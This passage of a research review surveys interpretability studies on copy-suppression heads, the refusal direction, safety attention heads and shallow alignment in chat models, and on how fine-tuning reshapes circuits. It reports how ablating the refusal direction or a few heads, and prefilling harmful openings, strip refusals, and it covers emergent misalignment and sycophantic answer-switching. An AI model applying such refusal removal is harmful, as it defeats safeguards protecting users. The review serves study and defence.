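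In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of stronger suppression in GPT-2. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then had it complete the same sentence. Normally it gave the true answer for only 412 of 10,000 prompts. When they multiplied the two suppression heads' attention to the false answer by 10, it gave the true answer for 5,274. But the heads hadn't retrieved the truth. The model gave the true answer 71 percent of the time when that answer was part of the subject's name and could be copied from there, but only 23 percent of the time when it wasn't. In 45 percent of the latter cases, the model gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

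Copy suppression also doesn't depend on whether a text is harmful. The OV circuit in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of nearly any content word the head attends to, so it suppresses "parasite" in an insult just as it does in a biology textbook. Refusal does depend on the request, so a model may decline to copy a threat for someone who wants to send it but copy the same words for a police report.

If training strengthened suppression everywhere, harmless copying would suffer. Campregher and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the false statements with true ones, so that copying gave the right answer. GPT-2 gave that answer less than 90 percent of the time with attention multiplied by 5, and less than 70 percent with attention multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent at 10, mostly writing "the" or "also" instead. These are large artificial changes, and each test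 involved a single token. But even a small effect would be obvious in a long document. If a model copies each token correctly 99 percent of the time, it reproduces a 200-token text without error only about 13 percent of the time. Names and nouns should also go wrong more often than "of" and "the".

In a more plausible version of the hypothesis, earlier layers detect a request to decline and increase the suppression heads' attention only then. This would change how the model uses the heads but not what they do. In GPT-2 Small, the attention of the layer 10 head depends on more than the predicted token. On the name task, the part of its input unrelated to that token's direction mattered slightly more than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what this other part represents, so it might include a signal about the request. In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues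 found a head that favoured copying when the answer was a place and opposed it when the answer was a language. But a head that responds to the type of word would treat the threat and the police report alike.

| Possible effect of refusal training | Copying a harmless contract | Copying the insulting letter | The letter again, with all suppression heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression is stronger on all text | Names and nouns go wrong | Names and nouns go wrong | The model copies it |
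| Suppression is stronger only for requests to decline | Exact copy | Copying fails, but not necessarily with an apology | The model copies it |
| Another component raises "Sorry" | Exact copy | Refusal | Refusal |

Chat models often copy harmless text well and refuse with a fluent apology, which fits the last row best. The last two rows could also both apply, with suppression lowering "Dear" while something else raises "Sorry".

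### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Nobody seems to have measured copy-suppression heads before and after refusal training, and the evidence from larger models is thin. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) searched the OV circuits of six models, including Llama-3.1 70B, for heads that promote or suppress 20 relations between words. Of the heads it classified, 20 to 36 percent suppressed at least one relation. Copying is only one of the 20 relations (another links a country to its capital), so these percentages aren't the share of copy-suppression heads. The method also leaves out the QK circuit, so it can't show whether a head responds to what the model is about to copy.

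Apart from work on heads that suppress an earlier answer when a user pushes back, the closest evidence from instruction-tuned models concerns negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 3-12B questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the model avoided "Madrid", one important head had reduced its attention to words that support that answer, like "Spain", from 36.3 to 8.6 percent. The word "not" caused this by shifting the residual stream in a similar way across questions, and subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. The model was recalling a fact rather than copying, so the result doesn't settle how refusal works. But it shows that an instruction-tuned model can hold back an answer by attending less to the words that support it, whereas a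 copy-suppression head attends more to the word it suppresses.

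## What refusal looks like inside a trained model

Copy suppression can lower a copied word's score but can't produce an apology. In chat models, refusal depends largely on a direction in the residual stream that researchers can find, remove and add.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream x at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. For position i and layer l, they computed

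r(i,l) = mean of x(i,l) on harmful instructions − mean of x(i,l) on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and template position. They tested the candidates on separate instructions and chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

To remove the direction, they subtracted the part of the residual stream that lies along it, at every layer and position:

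x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ points along the first of two axes, removing the component along r̂ turns the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but afterward they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second test, adding r at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

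So refusal depends on the direction, and adding the direction is enough to cause refusal. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues computed it by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. It also doesn't fully explain refusal in Llama-2 7B. After the direction was removed, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of test requests, but to only 22.6 percent when they followed its default system prompt, a standing instruction that stresses safety.

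Removing the direction hardly affected most other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 instead of 79.9 percent on a test of general knowledge and 90.8 instead of 91.2 percent on school mathematics, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell slightly across model families. This fits the case of the insulting letter, in which a separate component makes "Sorry" more likely and the copying head works as before, but none of these tests measured verbatim copying.

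Arditi and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that write to the refusal direction in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, by projecting each head's output onto that direction. They examined the eight heads with the largest contributions. These heads normally attend to the instruction. When a particular adversarial string followed the instruction, their attention moved to the string and their contribution fell sharply. The weights were the same in both cases, so a head can stop contributing to refusal just because its input has changed.

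### Does one direction suffice?

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

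Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. At the strengths reported, most of the directions caused refusals almost every time, so the similarity is partly a ceiling effect. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others a short statement that the model didn't understand.

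The directions differed more when they were removed. On a pool of requests from all the categories, removing a direction computed from one category stopped between 0 and 73.5 percent of refusals, and usually less than a quarter. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 69.5 to 87.1 percent. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core and that each also has features of its own. A single direction can therefore control refusal well, but it doesn't capture everything that happens when a model refuses.

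Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. They also showed that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Safety training could therefore leave the model's reading of the insulting letter intact and change only what follows from it.

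### A few attention heads matter most

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched for the heads that refusal depends on. For each harmful request, they ablated one head at a time and scored it by how much the model's output probabilities changed:

score(h) = D( output of the intact model ‖ output with head h ablated )

D is again the KL divergence. Since an intact chat model nearly always starts to refuse, a large divergence probably means a shift away from refusal. Ablating the top-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful answers from 4 to 64 percent in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna-7b.

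That head could differ from one request to the next, so they also looked for heads that matter across a set of requests. Ablating three such heads, out of 1,024, led Llama-2-7b-chat to give harmful answers about 72 percent of the time. Most heads had a negligible effect on their own, and the model started to produce nonsense when more than about three were removed together.

The result depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Zhou and colleagues flattened each head's attention, so that it attended equally to all earlier tokens. This raised the share of harmful answers to one set of requests by an average of 68 percentage points, while shrinking the heads' outputs raised it by only 2. They argue that safety heads work by picking out the harmful parts of a request, which flat attention prevents. Flat attention could also make a head write something abnormal that disrupts later layers. In that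 case, the experiment shows how easily a few heads can upset refusal, but is weaker evidence of where the model computes it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, started from the refusal direction. They scored each head by the size of its output o along that direction at the last token of the prompt:

score(h) = |o(h) · r| / ‖r‖

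They then ablated the highest-scoring heads in four chat models, and the share of harmful answers rose substantially. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered a request it had refused before they removed 50 of its 1,024 heads. But the score ignores the sign of a head's effect, so a head that works against refusal can rank as high as one that supports it. Ablating many heads also damages the model in other ways. With 200 heads removed, Qwen-7B gave vague replies to 46 percent of the requests, typically saying it wasn't sure what the user meant.

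These two searches found important heads in different layers, even in the same model. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues found the most important head in layer 2, while the heads that Huang and colleagues selected for every request were in layers 12 and 16. The methods may be finding different parts of one mechanism, since an early head can matter a lot without writing to the refusal direction. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes such an arrangement in three models, where a "gate" head in a middle layer triggers later heads that amplify the refusal signal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate supplied less than 1 percent of the direct effect on the output. Yet in all three models, disabling the gate suppressed most of the contributions tested in later heads.

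Heads that look alike in these searches can also have different functions. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether instructions were harmful, in a format where refusing would give the wrong answer. Removing the safety heads from Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the share of harmful instructions it identified from 89.0 to 51.5 percent, so those heads seem to help with recognition. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing them made no difference, but making them five times stronger reduced the share from 97.1 to 44.6 percent, probably because the model refused instead of judging.

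Two results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that safety training builds on heads that already exist. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b come from the same base model, and their ten most important safety heads overlapped considerably. The chat model also remained nearly as safe when the researchers replaced only its attention weights with those of the base model. Most refusals apparently didn't need the changes that post-training made to the attention weights. This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without altering its copying heads, although it doesn't show that the copying heads in this chat model were unaltered.

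### Are safety heads also induction heads?

Nobody appears to have measured whether safety fine-tuning changes the circuits that copy text from context. Deng and colleagues found "continuation heads" that promote continuing a text and compete with the safety heads, but they didn't test whether these are induction heads.

Feucht and colleagues ranked the induction heads of Llama-2-7b, and *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reused their list to study repetition. Llama-2-7b-chat has the same 1,024 heads in the same places, so it looks feasible to compare that list directly with the safety heads. If each list contained the top 2 percent, or about 20 heads, chance would produce an average overlap of 0.4 heads, so even three or four shared heads would be notable.

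The layers where heads are found are weak evidence about whether refusal and copying use the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads mostly in early-middle layers, between the layers that the two searches in Llama-2-7b-chat point to. In a reasoning model, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. A better test would be to ablate the safety heads and measure copying of random tokens, then ablate the token induction heads and measure refusals. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating safety heads had little effect on several question-answering and reasoning tests, but a model could do well on those without copying anything exactly.

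### Alignment acts mostly on the first few tokens

Refusals usually begin in the same way. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked how much of the difference between a chat model and its base model lies in those openings. They took a harmful answer y to each request x and, at each token position k, compared the two models' predictions given the same preceding text:

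D(k) = KL( chat model's probabilities given x and y before k ‖ base model's probabilities given the same )

Suppose the first token can only be "Sorry" or "Dear". If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 5 percent and the chat model gives it 95 percent, the divergence is 2.65 nats. If a later token also has only two options, and one model gives the first option 85 percent while the other gives it 90 percent, the divergence is about 0.01 nats.

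In both the Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It leaves a general weakness, because a chat model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it.

The base models could already complete a refusal once it was started. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. To make a model refuse, training therefore needs to do little more than make the opening of a refusal likely.

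There are also reasons to expect training to produce this shortcut. People who write example replies rarely start on a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that always opens with an apology also seldom produces the harmful beginnings that preference training could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights, because the base model predicts them well once the refusal has begun. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also predicts that the gradient will concentrate on early tokens, but on the grounds that every later prediction depends on them.

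These studies measured answers to harmful requests, not copying, so the link to copying is an inference. Refusal training seems to act mostly on whether the reply opens with "Dear" or "Sorry", before induction heads contribute much. If it opens with "Dear", those heads continue the copy in the part of the reply where the model's predictions differ least from the base model's. Refusal training would then probably change the induction heads little, and a model that had started to copy the letter would probably continue.

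This inference could be wrong because an attention head uses the same weights at every position, so a change that training makes to affect the first token could also affect the thousandth. It could also be wrong because different circuits can produce similar predictions, since other heads may compensate for a weaker one. The inference covers only refusal training, and the rest of post-training rewards long answers and may well affect later tokens.

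### Deeper alignment

Developers can train a model to refuse partway through a reply. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The new model diverged more from the base model at later tokens. When a harmful answer was already under way, it continued the answer in 2.8 to 4.5 percent of cases, down from 42.1 to 57.0 percent before this training. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

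The effect fades over longer answers. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place. The ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused to continue in at most 1.3 percent of cases, while a version with deeper alignment refused in 47 to 61 percent.

However, the information needed to refuse was still present. Zhang and colleagues inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at those tokens. In models from several families, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. It was much less accurate when trained on the last token the model had generated. Inserting the template tokens also made many models stop and refuse. Much as in the shallow case,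 the model represents the harm but doesn't use that representation while it continues the text.

Newer training methods may affect more of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as differing from their base models almost only in the first few tokens, but *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports high divergence throughout the response on safety data, with little on general data. A model trained this way might stop copying the letter halfway through. It would have to outweigh or redirect its induction heads while they were active, so the argument that refusal training is unlikely to change them is weaker for such models. The low divergence on general data suggests that harmless copying would survive, but the analysis didn't test copying.

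### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the first token they generate is not the first token of the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal through the chain of thought with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to estimate from the model's internal state how likely the model is to refuse. They applied the probe at every position.

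In several models with poor safety, the estimate rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the value found in safer models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no cliff.

The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect a harmful topic. Its high estimate before the drop therefore may not mean that the model was going to refuse.

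The evidence about the heads is stronger because it includes an intervention. Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each head's output at the point of the drop and found that a few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered its estimate. Ablating the 3 percent of heads that lowered it most brought the share of harmful answers below 10 percent. Further training on 700 examples, chosen because they had the largest drops, reduced two models' harmful answers on one set of requests from about 32 and 31 percent to 5 and 3 percent. That is probably too few examples to teach the models to recognise harm from scratch, so the training more likely changed how they used a signal they already had.

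Yin and colleagues suggest that the heads behind the cliff attend to something earlier in the reasoning, but don't test whether these are copying heads. If a model drafts its answer while reasoning, "Dear Martin" may already appear there, followed by the rest of the letter. Copying heads could then support "Dear" over a refusal from the first token of the answer. Yin and colleagues did find a smaller cliff when they cut the reasoning short, which fits this idea, but shortening the reasoning also changes many other things.

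## What fine-tuning does to circuits built in pretraining

Research on refusal suggests that safety training gives a model a way to decline requests while leaving most of its other abilities in place. How plausible this is depends on what fine-tuning usually does to a model's existing circuits. In studies of tasks such as counting, tracking objects and arithmetic, the effect varies with the task.

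### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models simple enough for the researchers to know which skills each one had. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. In the main task, fine-tuning teaches a model that can already count one letter in a string, such as "a", to count "b" instead.

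The researchers planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. If every string has exactly one more "b" than "a", the model can count the a's as before and add 1:

answer = g( f(x) )

Here f is the pretrained skill of counting a's, and g, called a wrapper, is the small change on top of it. To count the b's in "abbab", f gives 2 and g adds 1, which gives the correct answer of 3. This shortcut works only when the string has exactly one more b than it has a's, so for "aaab" the same wrapper gives 4 instead of 1.

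Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned the shortcut during fine-tuning and stopped giving correct counts of a's. But when fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count a's and made them worse at the new task. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the residual stream.

A third test was reverse fine-tuning, or training the model on the old task again. Models that had learned the shortcut recovered only somewhat faster, in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b's. Recovery took just 100 to 1,000 steps when the model had seen plenty of b's in pretraining and so hadn't needed the shortcut. The pruning result is better evidence that the skill survived, because deleting a dozen neurons is very unlikely to teach a model to count.

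Fine-tuning sometimes changed the old skill. In the Tracr models, whose attention patterns are easy to read, the fine-tuned model usually kept attending to the a's, but the attention pattern changed when the researchers removed the shortcut from the data and used a larger learning rate.

Jain and colleagues also took small language models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After one version of this training, 12 percent of the stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of reverse fine-tuning raised that to 56 percent. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent. Other versions of the training barely hid the ability to write twists, leaving them in up to 69 percent of stories.

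If safety fine-tuning leaves the copying circuits intact and only adds refusal on top, a model that refuses to copy the insulting letter should copy it after an intervention far too small to teach copying from scratch.

### Entity tracking

Larger models also reuse circuits from pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q". Each prompt described seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", where the next word should be "apple". The task is close to copying because the answer is in the prompt, but the unfinished sentence has a different word order from the earlier statements, so the model can't simply find the longest matching passage and continue it.

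The researchers traced the ability to 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure Reader heads gather information about the part of the prompt that mentions the box. Position Detector heads use this to find the object's position, and Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the end of the prompt. There, Value Fetcher heads attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, with the output of every other head replaced by its average.

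| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. Vicuna, the only chat model of the three, changed least. In the two arithmetic models, the original heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B. A new search of those two models found larger circuits of 175 heads that included roughly the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

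To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues took a model trained on arithmetic and patched the outputs of its heads into Llama-7B, one group at a time. Patching the Value Fetcher heads alone raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy. The arithmetic training had evidently improved the last step of the circuit, which copies a word from the prompt.

### Training for and against copying a name

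*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The circuit for this task includes previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that copy the correct name, and heads that suppress it. Before fine-tuning, the correct name's logit was 3.55 higher than the other name's. The difference grew to 6.32 after one pass through 6,360 sentences and to 26.83 after a hundred passes.

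Most of the gain came from heads that were already in the circuit. After a hundred passes, heads that had joined during fine-tuning supplied only 0.41 of the new circuit's lead of 26.65. Some heads changed roles, including a backup head that became a main copying head and whose direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. More general training had much smaller effects, with a lead of 5.39 for an instruction-tuned GPT-2 and 3.46 for one trained on Wikipedia text.

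The researchers then trained the model on three altered versions of the sentences, with very different results.

In one version, a random name replaced the correct one, so that "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca" became "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". After three passes, the main copying heads no longer copied the correct name. The researchers traced the damage to earlier heads, which normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name but after training steered them away from both names. At least part of the change in the copying heads' behavior therefore came from a change in their input.

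In another version, the repeated name was the answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, "Rebecca" went from leading "Mark" by 3.55 to trailing it by 11.06. The copying heads now promoted "Mark", and the heads that had suppressed "Rebecca" suppressed "Mark" instead.

The third version changed the giver, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". No name appears twice before the answer, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. The researchers expected this to weaken those heads, but found no noticeable change in the circuit.

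After the two kinds of training that damaged the circuit, three to five passes through the original sentences restored it and made it stronger than before the damage. These experiments cover one small model, though the same pattern appeared in its circuit for comparing numbers. They are the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change copying heads. But the training data penalised the correct copy in every sentence, and nothing in the prompt indicated when copying was wrong and when it was right. Refusal training normally does provide such a distinction, because the requests to decline differ from the requests to fulfil.

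### Tasks the model can't yet do

GPT-2 was already good at completing the name sentences, so training could build on a working circuit. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks where the base model did badly. Full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18 to 79 percent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16 to 92 percent on number sequences.

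They described each circuit as a set of nodes (attention heads and MLP layers) joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. To estimate the importance of an edge, they calculated how much the model's output would change if the edge carried its value from an altered problem, and kept the top 5 percent. As training went on, they counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit:

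change rate = average over checkpoints of [ number that entered or left / number in the first circuit ]

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The researchers found similar patterns in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by reconnecting components the model already has.

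The ratio of edges to nodes is weaker evidence than it looks. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so edges would tend to turn over faster than nodes even without any systematic change. Still, an increase from 18 to 79 percent must come from a substantial change in what the network computes.

Instruction tuning seems to change connections less. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradict a well-known fact. Some heads promote the answer in the prompt, and others promote the answer the model has memorised. Each pair of models shared eight or nine of its ten most important heads and 28 to 38 of its top 50 edges. Yet the tuned models accepted a short false statement much less often, so the same heads can support quite different behaviour. Suppressing the five heads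 that most favoured the prompt made both the base and the tuned models follow it less.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model with one fine-tuned for cybersecurity. Both models use broadly the same circuit to classify PowerShell commands, but a different attention head in the same late layer dominates in the fine-tuned model.

The size of a circuit does not reliably show whether training has replaced it. Prakash and colleagues found that circuits grew, while *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning roughly halved them. Training designed to concentrate a behaviour in few components produced circuits that were, on average, less than a quarter of the size left by ordinary fine-tuning. The training objective affects how much a circuit changes, even when the task stays the same.

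### New heads after reasoning training

The strongest claim that post-training creates new mechanisms concerns reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits in models before and after training to write long solutions to math problems. It calls a head emergent if it belongs to the circuit only after training. In models trained on a stronger model's solutions, the circuit kept about two-thirds of its original heads and all its MLP layers, and gained many new heads.

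The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model themselves and mapped its circuit every 100 steps. With supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, about half of the emergent heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones, far fewer heads emerged, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. In a small Llama model, however, GRPO also added many heads late in training.

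Ablation gives mixed support for the importance of these heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, removing some of them lowered the score on one mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30, and on the next year's competition from 26.6 to 16.6 percent. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing such heads raised the scores from 40.0 to 53.3 percent and from 43.3 to 46.6 percent. Removing about ten of the heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning lowered scores much more, often to near zero. But removing a set of heads for trivia questions also reduced every score of the smaller model to zero, so a drop to near zero doesn't prove that the removed heads were specific to reasoning.

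The comparison also has a problem, because Park and colleagues mapped each model's circuit on text typical of that model. The original model's answers began with phrases like "To determine the", and the reasoning model's with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that responds to the second style would count as emergent even if it already responded to that style in the original model. Ruling this out would require mapping both models on the same text.

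### Reinforcement learning that reopens an old mode

Training sometimes improves a model by giving it access to something it could already do. Qwen3 models can answer immediately or after a long chain of thought. The prompt template switches the thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block, two markers with nothing between them. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to these models with thinking switched off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, but its answers also became longer and contained ten times as many phrases like "wait" and "let me check".

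Eight directions at each layer separate the two modes in the original model. Replacing the trained model's activations along only those directions with the original model's, as the trained model wrote, removed 75 percent of the improvement. The same replacement along eight high-variance directions removed 22 percent, and along random directions it removed none. Putting the trained model's activations into the original model along the eight separating directions gave it half of the improvement.

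A few heads account for much of the change. Copying one head's output from the trained model into the original reproduced 44 percent of the shift in activations towards the thinking mode. That head is in the top 0.2 percent of heads for attention to the empty thinking block. In the original model, blocking attention to the empty block in 5 percent of heads moved the predictions most of the way to those of the thinking mode. So training appears to have weakened a signal that kept the model from thinking at length. But the head experiments measured activations rather than accuracy, and a quarter of the improvement remained after the swap, so training may also have taught the model something new.

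### Putting the original heads back

The name sentences showed that harmful training can change the circuit a model uses for a narrow task. Emergent misalignment is a broader effect, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked how much of this effect depends on a few attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is already a chat model, so "original" here means the model before the harmful training.

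First, they computed a misalignment direction v in much the same way as the refusal direction. They ran the fine-tuned model on one good and one bad answer to each of 50 prompts, averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens, and subtracted the average for the good answers from the average for the bad ones.

Next, they ranked the heads. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the output of one head in the original model with that head's output in the fine-tuned model, at every token of the prompt. The score of the head is how far this moved the residual stream h towards v at a later layer:

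score = cos( h with the head replaced, v ) − cos( h, v )

They did this for each of 368 heads and kept the top five for each fine-tuned model. Three heads appeared in all three lists.

The last step reverses the direction of the replacement. The fine-tuned model generates an answer, and the original model processes the same text at every step. The researchers replace the fine-tuned model's output at the five chosen heads with the original model's. The rest of the fine-tuned model runs as usual. As a control, they do the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

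| Harmful training | Misaligned answers | With five chosen heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but in the finance and sports models the effect is too large to dismiss as noise.

The experiment can't show that the harmful training rewrote these five heads. The original model computes the replacement outputs from its own residual stream, so the replacement could work just as well if only the heads' input had changed. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this limit, which also applies to the patching between models by Prakash and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues.

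Copying only the weights separates the two. The head then has its old weights but still receives the fine-tuned model's input.

| Result for a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced | Where the change probably lies |
|---|---|
| Replacing the head's output removes it, and so does restoring the old weights | In the head |
| Replacing the head's output removes it, but restoring the old weights doesn't | In the head's input |
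| Neither removes it | Elsewhere in the network |

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) copied weights in this way to study a different behaviour. Chat models often abandon a correct answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, restoring the outputs of eight heads to what they were without the remark undid 69 to 92 percent of these switches. But when the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the chat model, the chat model switched almost as often as before. Those weights partly determine what a head attends to and what it writes. The researchers also tested the remaining weights in only one model, with the same result.

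The heads already did this job in the base models, most of which also follow misleading remarks in plain text. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary chat examples, none with a misleading remark, was enough to make it follow such remarks in chat format. Reinforcement learning later strengthened this behaviour. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 percent of the way towards the other's behaviour. The six layers lie just below the heads that attend to the suggested answer, so reinforcement learning seems to work largely by changing the input to those heads.

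Nobody seems to have applied this pair of tests to copying heads and refusal.

### When training leaves a circuit alone

A circuit will probably survive fine-tuning if it already helps with the new objective and a smaller change elsewhere in the model can correct the remaining errors. Training changes weights in proportion to how much they contribute to the error, so it changes a circuit little when the circuit's output is already right. If the output is wrong only in some situations, it may be enough to slightly change when the rest of the model uses it.

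Most of the contrary cases fit this explanation. Pythia had no adequate circuit for arithmetic, so training had to build or reconnect one. Training on the altered name sentences damaged the copying heads when the name they would normally copy was always the wrong answer. When only the giver changed, copying "Rebecca" was still right, and the circuit stayed the same. Reasoning training fits less closely. Reinforcement learning usually added fewer heads than supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because it starts from the model's own answers instead of making the model imitate solutions it wouldn't have written. The misalignment result doesn't count for or against the explanation until someone separates the effects of the heads' weights from those of their input.

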